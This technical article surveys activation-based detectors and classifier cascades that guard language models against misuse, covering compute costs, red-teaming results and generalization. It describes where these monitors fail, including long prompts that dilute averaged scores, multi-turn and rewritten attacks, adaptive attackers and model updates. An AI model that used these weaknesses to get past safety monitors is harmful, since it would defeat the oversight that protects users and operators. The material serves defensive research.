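A detector this cheap can run on all traffic, and a text classifier can then check the few exchanges it flags. Anthropic's production system, which Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026, works this way. It guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

1. A linear detector scores every exchange while the model writes.
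2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This happens to about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores: final score = 0.55 × detector + 0.45 × classifier.
4. If the final score is too high, the system refuses. This happens to 0.05% of traffic.

Say the detector gives an exchange a score of 3 and the refusal threshold is 0. If the classifier scores it −4, the final score is −0.15 and the answer continues. If the classifier scores it −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system refuses, even though the classifier's score alone leaned toward "harmless".

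Combining the detector's scores with the Haiku classifier's helps because the two make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, the Haiku classifier's scores correlated less with the detector's than with those of a second, smaller text classifier. The detector and the Haiku classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two text classifiers together, even though the second pair uses more compute. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks it used to measure success, which inflates the results. But equal weights did almost as well for the winning pair, so its results are probably inflated only slightly.

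Cunningham and colleagues compare this production system with three earlier ones. The last-generation system checks prompts and answers separately, and the exchange classifier reads them together. The two-stage text system puts a smaller text classifier in front of a larger one, and the production system replaces that smaller classifier with the detector.

| System | Compute (last generation = 100) | High-risk attacks found | Red-teaming attempts | Attacks per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
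|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage text system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A high-risk attack is one that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to develop. For the other three systems, the paper gives only the time spent on successful attacks, not the total hours. High-risk attacks on the two-stage text system took 33 hours on average. The times for the first two systems cover only attacks that answered all eight questions. Four such attacks on the last-generation system took an average of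 27 hours, and one on the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

### Where the savings come from

The figures for the two-stage text system explain almost all of the production system's compute use. In the two-stage system, the first classifier read all traffic and used about 77% of the 27.8 units. The second read about 10% of traffic and used the remaining 6.4 units. At 5.5% of traffic, the second classifier would use 3.5 units, which is the production system's entire total. The detector itself uses too little compute to show up in these figures.

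It's harder to express 3.5 units as a share of the model's own computation. The earlier *Constitutional Classifiers* paper reports a 23% overhead for its system. If the last-generation system in the table has about the same overhead, the production system adds roughly 0.8%.

The improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38%, a figure from Sharma and colleagues' paper. Within the table, the refusal rate falls from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the production system. Compared with the two-stage text system, the production system uses an eighth as much compute and refuses about 14 more requests per 100,000. The systems guarded different models at different times, so differences in traffic may explain some of that gap. The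 production figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, which normally means scoring real requests without acting on the results.

The evidence on robustness is also weaker than it looks, because so few attacks succeeded. At the two-stage text system's rate, we would expect 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of seeing one or none would be 48%. Even at the last generation's rate, it would be about 12%. Anthropic says in its public summary, *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. That matches the table, but it is based on two attacks where the earlier rate would predict about four.

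The team also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the two-stage systems. Nobody in the reward program found an attack that got either system to answer all eight questions, but outside experts did find such attacks on the two-stage text system, using automated tools and considerable effort. I read the results as good evidence that the production system needs much less compute, and I see no sign in them that it is less robust.

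### What a stopped answer saves

If the system stops 0.05% of answers halfway through, and those answers would have been of average length, the model writes 0.025% fewer tokens. For a service that generates a billion tokens a day, this saves 250,000 tokens a day, or about 400 answers of 600 tokens each.

Each stop saves half an answer on average, so this saving disappears if half the stopped users reword their request and get a full answer.

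Replacing the text classifier with a linear detector saves more compute than stopping early, because it avoids running a second model on every exchange. In the example of the 27-billion-parameter model, the replacement saves about 15% of the model's compute, roughly 600 times what stopping saves.

For early stopping to matter, the guardrail would have to fire much more often. This table shows the share of answers it would have to stop halfway to recover the cost of detection, ignoring the cost of reading prompts:

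| Detection method | Cost relative to the guarded model | Share of answers stopped to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Linear detector | 0.0007% | 0.0014% |
| GAVEL | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic's production system (rough estimate) | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 4-billion-parameter text classifier | 15% | 30% |

At a flag rate of 0.05%, stopping early saves far more compute than a linear detector uses, but only about 3% of the compute that Anthropic's full system uses.

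Stopping early saves more compute when the guardrail flags more responses, but a high flag rate usually has a drawback. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary UltraChat conversations. Stopping all of those halfway would reduce decoding by 4.4%, but all of that saving would come from cutting off users with harmless requests. Goodfire's detectors found reward hacking in at least half of the attempts at some benchmarks. Stopping those attempts halfway would save at least a quarter of the tokens if they were of average length, but someone would usually have to rerun the tasks.

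Stopping early could save much more compute if the flagged answers are long. For example, if the flagged requests are agent tasks that run 100 times as long as an average answer, stopping 0.05% of requests halfway saves about 2.4% of all tokens. An operator can estimate the saving from its logs by counting the tokens in flagged answers as well as the number of answers.

### The price of a second answer

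Rerouting costs more than stopping because a second model has to read the whole conversation and write an answer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives Fable 5's launch price as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At that price, a 20,000-token conversation with a 1,000-token answer costs 25 cents, including 20 cents for reading the conversation.

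If the second model charges half as much as Fable (an assumption for illustration), a request rerouted before Fable writes anything costs 20 + 12.5 = 32.5 cents, 30% more than using Fable alone. If the classifier fires halfway through the answer and the second model starts again, the total is 35 cents. The service has to run both models regardless of who pays. Rerouting 5% of such requests before the answer begins would raise total costs by 1.5%, more than the estimated cost of Anthropic's entire detection system for Sonnet 4.5.

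Switching models can still save compute over a long conversation. If later turns stay with the model that uses less compute, each one uses less than it would have with the first model, and after enough turns the savings exceed the extra compute used for the switch.

Rerouting also adds less overhead as classifiers become more precise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. If those two areas account for nearly all blocks, the figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

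### Steering one request in a batch

Adding a vector to an activation takes very little arithmetic. But a serving engine, the software that runs a model for many users, processes requests in batches using highly optimized code, which steering interrupts.

Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *EasySteer*, measured the effect with a steering tool they built into vLLM, a widely used serving engine. They ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single graphics card and steered every token of every request. The steering vectors contained only zeros, so the answers stayed the same length and any slowdown came from the steering operation itself. These are the speeds in tokens per second:

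| Steering | Batch, answers up to 128 tokens | Batch, answers up to 2,048 tokens | One request at a time, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,248 | 7,563 | 67.8 |
| One layer | 9,194 (−10%) | 7,244 (−4%) | 58.6 (−14%) |
| All 28 layers | 8,991 (−12%) | 7,074 (−6%) | 56.8 (−16%) |
| Three vectors at all layers | 8,307 (−19%) | 6,854 (−9%) | 52.3 (−23%) |

Steering one layer causes most of the slowdown of steering all 28, so the additions can't be the main cause. The most likely explanation is a fixed overhead from having the steering code in the engine. If so, the percentage slowdown should be smaller on large models, which take longer to compute each token.

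The choice of software affects speed much more than the number of steered layers does. When all layers were steered and answers were long, EasySteer generated 7,074 tokens per second, while repeng, an older tool, generated 317. Much of that gap must come from vLLM, since repeng runs on a slower general-purpose library.

In *EasySteer*'s benchmark every request is steered, while a guardrail might need to steer one request in 2,000. Within a batch, the engine can give each request its own gate:

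hᵢ ← hᵢ + gᵢαv

where gᵢ is 1 for flagged requests and 0 for the rest. The unflagged requests keep their activations, but they still wait for the extra step. If the overhead resembles Xu and colleagues' figures for one or all layers, the service loses 4% to 12% of its batch throughput in order to steer 0.05% of its requests. That is far more than a linear detector costs, and far more than stopping saves.

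Installing steering on a small group of servers and sending flagged requests there may take less compute than installing it on the main servers. The second group has to process each flagged prompt again, but this adds little compute because so few requests are flagged. The user would notice a pause, mostly in long conversations.

AlphaSteer can't use this arrangement, because it multiplies every activation by a matrix at each steered layer, whether or not the request is harmful. With 4,096 numbers per activation, that takes about 34 million operations per token at each layer. Steering five layers would add about 1% to the arithmetic of an 8-billion-parameter model.

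Another option is to steer once instead of at every token. A model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens in memory, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes this cache once and then lets the model decode normally. On an H100, a data-center graphics chip, this took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as no steering, while ordinary steering took about 15. The gap grew with larger batches. Ordinary steering slowed the model much more here than in Xu and colleagues' batched tests, probably because the steering software was less optimized. The paper tested the method's settings on school science questions, so those tests don't show whether a single change to the cache would keep the model refusing throughout a long answer.

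The largest models don't fit on one chip, so engineers use tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer across several chips. According to *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026), two open-source steering libraries, llm-steer and steering-vectors, do not yet support this at scale. Operators of such models may therefore have to write their own steering code, but they can stop an answer using the serving engine's ordinary ability to end a request.

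### Letting the model assess its own conversation

The guarded model can also assess a conversation itself with little extra compute, because the KV cache already holds the conversation, which a separate classifier would have to process in full. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in the review system mentioned earlier, which Anthropic has run since June. After each response, the system adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. The model then outputs whether the request may be harmful, the type of harm, how urgently a person should review it, whether the model refused, and a one-sentence explanation.

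On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false positive rate. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed.

According to a Hindi-language news report from ABP Live, the guardrail adds about 10 tokens and less than 2% more compute. Those figures are consistent for an answer of around 600 tokens, where 10 more tokens is a 1.7% increase. For a 50-token answer, 10 more tokens would add 20% to the decoding. Ten tokens also seem too few for a one-sentence explanation, so the system may write one only for some conversations.

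ABP Live contrasts the 2% with 24% for Anthropic's older safeguards. The 24% is close to the 23% that Sharma and colleagues reported, so it seems to describe the system that the two-stage design improved on. Self-assessment seems to use more compute than the newer two-stage system, which adds roughly 0.8%, but the two-stage figures concern only weapons and self-assessment covers many more kinds of misuse. ABP Live reports that it flagged more than 100,000 cases involving child abuse material from a single customer in August.

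Self-assessment can't save tokens by stopping early, because it begins after the answer is complete. Anthropic's real-time safeguards still handle blocking, BusinessToday reports. Self-assessment would be a weak replacement for them, since attackers got past it in 54% of cases in an internal cybersecurity test where it was the only safeguard, according to ABP Live.

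## How well do detectors work on prompts they were not built on?

A detector's error rates apply only to prompts like the ones in its test. Training finds a difference between two groups of examples, which may not be the concept the engineer had in mind. Suppose all the harmful examples are short questions about crime and all the harmless ones are long office documents. A detector could separate them perfectly by length alone. It would then miss a harmful request in a long document and flag a short question about the weather.

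Distribution shift exposes shortcuts like this. Users paste longer files, write in other languages or spread a request over several turns, and attackers look for wording that the training data didn't contain. Some shifts do little damage (GAVEL's detectors kept working in Spanish and Mandarin), but others make a detector nearly useless.

### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained detectors on one harmful and one harmless collection of prompts at a time. The detectors were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but lost most of that accuracy on harmful prompts from other collections. For Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on harmful questions from BeaverTails caught 29% of HarmBench requests and 42% of AdvBench requests. One trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught 7.5% and 15%, respectively.

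These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the harmful prompts still scored higher than harmless ones. If the harmful prompts did score higher, a lower threshold would recover part of the loss.

To find out what the detectors had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless without changing their grammar, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The detectors still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them, the false positive rate fell to between 0% and 17%, so the detectors had evidently been responding to the phrasing. Alarming words also caused false positives, at a rate of 40% to 80% on XSTest's harmless questions.

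Wang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It reached 84% to 100% accuracy, usually above 95%, on held-back prompts from the same collections. This shows that the usual test, which uses such prompts, can't distinguish a detector that recognizes harm from one that recognizes vocabulary, although it doesn't prove that the activation detectors used the same words.

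### Testing for shortcuts

One remedy is to hold out whole sources instead of random prompts. If an engineer has harmful prompts from five collections, she can train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each collection has been the test set. A large gap between these results and results on randomly held-out prompts means the detector has learned something about the collections themselves.

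Harmless twins, like the bread question, test for the opposite error, flagging a harmless prompt. Each twin should share a harmful prompt's length, topic or wording but not its purpose. A detector that fires on both has probably learned to detect what they share. The engineer can then add some twins to the training data and keep others for the next test.

Held-out tests also fail if the same text appears in both the training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks for testing their Gemini detectors, but they removed 1,711 whose underlying requests matched training examples, which left 436.

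Detectors for agents need further checks, because an attack can change everything the agent does afterwards. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough (2026)* proposes a protocol for testing detectors of malicious instructions on an agent's screen. The protocol tests detectors across different injected instructions and templates. It also replays the same recorded actions with and without the attack, so that a detector can't succeed just by noticing that the agent behaved differently.

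### How Google tested its detectors

Kramár and colleagues built their January 2026 study of Gemini 2.5 Flash around distribution shift. They used training data to fit the detectors, validation data to choose the threshold and the best of 100 trained copies, and test data to measure the errors:

| Prompts | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
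| Short harmless security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks and their harmless twins | yes | no | yes |
| Long prompts, harmful and harmless | no | no | yes |
| Known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten by another model | no | no | yes |

Even where all three columns are marked yes, the data differ. The ordinary training prompts came from one Google product, and the validation and test prompts came from another. The test set contained only coding prompts, which were absent from the validation set. This prevents the team from choosing a threshold that happens to suit the test.

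The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team made them by surrounding coding requests with large amounts of related code, and made the long attacks in a similar way. Training on such prompts was possible but raised the cost 22-fold, because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory. The team therefore wanted a detector that could learn from short prompts and work on long ones.

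### Averages, maximums and windows

The simplest way to score a whole prompt is to average the scores of its tokens. Suppose a harmful passage has ten tokens that score +5, every other token scores −1, and the detector fires when the average is above 0. In a 20-token prompt, the average is 2 and the detector fires. In a 1,000-token prompt, the average is (50 − 990)/1,000, or −0.94, and the detector misses the same passage.

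Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution, but one odd token in a harmless prompt is then enough for a false alarm. A compromise is to average the scores within every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest average:

| Method | 20 tokens, harmful passage | 1,000 tokens, harmful passage | 1,000 harmless tokens, one scoring +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | −0.94 | −0.99 |
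| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Highest ten-token average | 5 | 5 | −0.4 |

A detector that scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token raises more false alarms on longer prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance. A threshold chosen on short prompts can therefore be much too low for long ones.

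An attention detector takes a weighted average, in which each token's weight depends on its activation, so tokens that look relevant count for more. But enough harmless tokens can still outweigh them. If each of the ten harmful tokens counts 1,000 times as much as a harmless one, their total weight is 10,000, compared with 900,000 for the harmless tokens in a very long prompt. The weighted average is about −0.93, hardly better than a plain average.

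The detector that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest average.

### Errors by type of shift

These are the error rates in percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears in the last column as a text classifier, with instructions to look for cyberattacks:

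| Test | Linear, average | Linear, highest running average | Attention | Attention with windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5 | 13.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Harmless multi-turn security chats flagged | 8 | 75 | 3 | 11 | 20 |
| Short attacks missed | 14 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Long attacks missed | 99 | 2 | 88 | 3 | 6 |
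| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63 | 5 | 36 | 26 | 14 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 48 | 14 | 43 | 42 | 21 |

The two averaging detectors fail on long attacks, much as you would expect from the arithmetic of averaging. In Kramár and colleagues' results, attention detectors raise no false alarms and miss 88% of attacks, which contradicts their statement that these detectors fire too often on long prompts.

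The linear detector that keeps its highest running average has excellent results in the last five rows, but it also flags three quarters of the harmless security conversations and about one in seven ordinary long prompts. A design that took a plain maximum missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

Windows solve most of the length problem without these false alarms, but they help much less with multi-turn attacks. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so more data might help. The false positive rates for multi-turn chats are also rough, because the test seems to have had only 61 such chats (the rates are all multiples of 1/61).

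An attention detector trained on long prompts missed 1.3% of long attacks, so the original failure came from training data as well as design. Ordinary attention detectors were among the best on 12 public datasets where the training and test prompts were similar. An operator whose users only send short messages might reasonably prefer one.

The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the ones that score well. It tried about 2,500 detector designs and independently arrived at maximum-like methods. Its best design performed about as well overall as the windowed detector. However, the scoring used in the search included some long prompts, so the design's success on long prompts is weaker evidence of generalization.

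### Sending the uncertain cases to a language model

The windowed detector's overall weighted error was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Flash. When the team gave missed attacks less weight, the detector did better, with an error of 0.88% compared with 1.32% for Flash. So whether a detector matches a language model depends partly on how much weight the operator gives to missed attacks. The detector costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash.

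Combining them worked better than using either alone. At its best settings, the two-threshold cascade described earlier sends about 8% of cases to Flash, though an appendix gives about 3% for the same settings. Even a cascade that cost a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower error than Flash. The error bars overlap considerably, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

Past a certain point, sending more cases to Flash raised the error, because the detector is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. Replacing Flash with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't help at any level of spending.

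Under distribution shift, a cascade can miss attacks because it corrects errors only where the detector's score is uncertain, and an unfamiliar attack can produce a confidently low score. The averaging detector in the earlier example gives a long prompt containing a harmful passage nearly the same score as a harmless prompt, so the cascade would not send that prompt to Flash. An operator can reduce this risk by also sending a random sample of low-scoring prompts to the second model and checking how many it flags.

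Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defense. Rewording can accidentally make a request harmless, so the team counted a rewritten attack as successful only if a grader also judged the model's answer harmful. The windowed detector's misses on these attacks therefore include requests that still drew harmful answers.

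The study covers prompts only, unlike the red-teaming of Anthropic's two-stage system, which also checks answers. Kramár and colleagues didn't test whether a detector could flag an answer partway through, even though some attacks may be easier to recognize once the model starts to comply.

### kNNGuard, a bank of examples instead of training

When a detector fails on a new kind of prompt, developers usually collect examples and retrain it. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, replace training with a bank of labeled prompts, typically 50 safe and 50 unsafe. The system runs these prompts through an ordinary language model once and stores the activations. It then classifies a new prompt by comparing its activations with the stored ones.

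In the standard settings, the detector compares the new prompt with its 13 nearest bank examples at each of nine layers. It weights each example by one divided by its distance, so closer examples count for more. Suppose it used only three neighbors, with an unsafe example at a distance of 0.2, a safe one at 0.4 and another unsafe one at 0.5. The weights would be 5, 2.5 and 2, and the risk score would be the unsafe share of the total weight, (5 + 2)/9.5, or about 0.74.

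The system averages the layers' scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the bank's two groups well. It makes the same comparison using sentence embeddings from a small text model, then uses whichever score is further from 0.5, or blends the two if they are about equally far from it.

Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary from the security company that developed the method with Lancaster University, reports an average F1 of 87.4% across six areas, compared with 82.7% for the best comparable trained classifier for keeping a chatbot on topic. kNNGuard took 47 milliseconds per prompt, against 126 for the classifier. The company warns that the comparison is incomplete because it tested each competing method only in relevant areas.

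F1 varied widely between tasks. It was 99% for two kinds of coding prompts and 95% for medical ones. If all six areas count equally in the average, the other three (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) must average about 77%. Off-topic questions are apparently much easier to detect than attacks.

Computing a new 100-example bank took about eight seconds. With 13,854 examples, it took just under seven minutes, compared with nearly seven hours for training the same model as a classifier. These times don't include finding and labeling the examples, and it may take an expert days to choose 50 good ones.

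### When the bank contains only short prompts

Like any other training set, a bank can cover too narrow a range of prompts. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, built banks of prompts up to 256 tokens long and tested them on two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. For harmful content, the activation score's average AUC was 0.74 on short prompts but 0.55 on prompts over 1,000 tokens, which is little better than guessing.

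One cause is that activations drift as a prompt gets longer, a finding Ronchetti credits to Kale and Vishwanath's *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026). The last token's activation combines information from all the text before it, so it changes with the amount of text even if the meaning stays similar. In Qwen, the average activation of short harmless prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the bank's harmless average, compared with 0.26 for long harmless prompts.

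The text model in kNNGuard reads only the first 256 tokens, but it did better than the activation score on long harmful prompts, with an average AUC of 0.79. The harmful topic usually ran through the whole text, so the opening was enough. Cutting every prompt to the same length also removed the mismatch in length with the bank.

Ronchetti added a second bank for longer prompts, with 50 examples of each kind, and had the system choose a bank by token count. This raised the activation score's AUC on long prompts from 0.55 to 0.72. Scoring the activation at every 256th token, then averaging the two highest scores, raised it to 0.83. Google's windowed detector works on the same principle. A single bank of mixed-length prompts also helped with long prompts but slightly worsened results on short ones.

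The repair worked much less well on another task, checking whether an answer agrees with a passage the model has just read. The AUC fell from 0.99 on short prompts to 0.56 on long ones, and the second bank raised it only to 0.61. Scoring earlier tokens didn't help, because the answer came at the end.

Length may not explain that whole drop, because the source of the prompts changed too. The bank of short prompts came from a single dataset, while the longer prompts came from several others.

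### SIREN, signals from every layer

In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to make a detector more general by combining evidence from the whole network. Their system, SIREN, averages each layer's activations over the text, then trains a linear detector on each layer's averages. A penalty pushes most of the detectors' weights toward zero, and SIREN keeps only the activation values with the largest weights. In Llama-3.2-1B, one setting kept 571 of 32,706 values.

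Next, SIREN multiplies each layer's surviving numbers by a weight based on that layer's F1:

layer weight = (F1 − lowest F1)/(highest F1 − lowest F1)

If three layers score 70, 75 and 80, their weights are 0, 0.5 and 1. A small neural network takes all the weighted numbers as input and classifies the text as harmful or not. With Qwen3-4B, the best single layer had an F1 of about 79%, while the combination reached 86.7%.

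The researchers trained SIREN on the training portions of seven safety datasets and compared it with text classifiers built from the same base models. On the test portions, SIREN averaged 86.7% against 83.4% for Qwen3Guard-4B, and 86.3% against 77.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Because the test prompts came from the same datasets as SIREN's training data, these results are little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar prompts.

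The Think dataset, which was not used to train SIREN, is a better test. It contains the written reasoning of three models responding to harmful prompts, which human annotators checked for violations. Even the safe examples concern harmful requests, so it is harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing the topic. Among the 8-billion-parameter models, SIREN's F1 was on average 11.2 points higher than the text classifiers'.

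SIREN also worked on unfinished text, although it was trained only on complete texts. On Think, it caught more harmful reasoning than Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier built for unfinished text, both at the end of the harmful passage and up to 256 tokens later. But SIREN averages over all the text so far, so a long harmless context could dilute the signal from a harmful passage, as it did for Google's averaging detectors. The Think results aren't evidence that SIREN would find one harmful paragraph in a 900,000-token prompt.

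SIREN's results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, who trained each detector on one harmful and one harmless dataset, mostly using the last token's activations at the last layer. SIREN used seven datasets and every layer. Its more varied training data seems at least as likely as its design to explain the difference in results. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalization requires both varied data and a suitable design.

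### How the action changes the damage

The harm from a false alarm on an unfamiliar prompt depends on what the guardrail does when the detector fires. Suppose a company starts using a model to summarize contracts, and the detector wrongly fires on 40% of them. If the guardrail stops the answer, 40% of the summaries fail, and someone will complain the same day. If it steers the model, users may get vague or incorrect summaries without knowing why, and the problem could last for months.

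With escalation, most users would notice only a delay, provided that the second checker handles contracts well, but the system uses more computing. If it normally escalates 5% of requests but escalates 40% of contracts, and contracts become a tenth of its traffic, the escalated share rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40%, or 8.5%. Operators can treat a sudden rise like this as a warning that the traffic has changed.

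When the detector misses harm, the choice of action makes no difference, except that a milder action may let the operator lower the threshold. Protection against unfamiliar attacks therefore has to come from safeguards that fail in different ways, such as a text classifier, the model's own refusals or a later review of the account.

A system may also be able to detect that a prompt is unfamiliar. In Ronchetti's tests on Qwen, the average distance to the nearest bank examples rose from 0.71 for short prompts to 0.87 for long ones. A system could escalate any prompt far from every example in the bank, whatever the prompt's risk score. Ronchetti didn't test this rule, and an attacker could still write a harmful prompt that lies close to harmless examples.

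### When the model changes

An operator can also cause distribution shift by updating the model. Suppose a detector has w = (1, 0) and a threshold of 2, and a threat gives the activation (3, 0), which scores 3. The new version of the model might represent the same threat as (1.8, 2.4). The concept is just as strong, since both activations have length 3, but the score is now 1.8 and the detector no longer fires. The activations for some harmless subject may also have moved toward w and begun to cause false alarms.

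If the model changes but its activations have as many numbers as before, the detector will still produce scores and the guardrail's software won't report an error. A small update might move the relevant directions only slightly, but a new model could make the scores meaningless. The experiments on Gemini, kNNGuard's long prompts and SIREN all used fixed models, so they don't show how much accuracy a detector loses after an update.

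An operator should keep the labeled texts, not just the activations computed from them, because the texts remain usable after the model is updated. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk to speed up experiments, but an update makes those files obsolete. The operator then has to run the texts through the new version, refit the detector and choose a new threshold. Refitting can be quick. Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN for Qwen3-4B in six hours on one data-center graphics chip, and fitting kNNGuard takes seconds.

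Testing the new detector takes longer. An operator who wants a false positive rate of 0.05% needs to test it on about 20,000 harmless prompts, which would produce about ten false alarms at that rate. The operator also has to repeat the tests for long prompts, multi-turn conversations and harmless twins, because a detector can improve on one and get worse on another. Running the new detector on live traffic without letting it act is a sensible last step. A text classifier can guard the service in the meantime.

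kNNGuard offers a way to avoid some of this work. Its activations can come from a separate, frozen model, and the bank then stays valid when the company replaces the model that writes the answers. The cost is an extra model that has to read every prompt, which gives up much of the saving that makes activation detectors attractive. Even then, the new answering model may attract different users and different attacks, so the old error rates still need checking.
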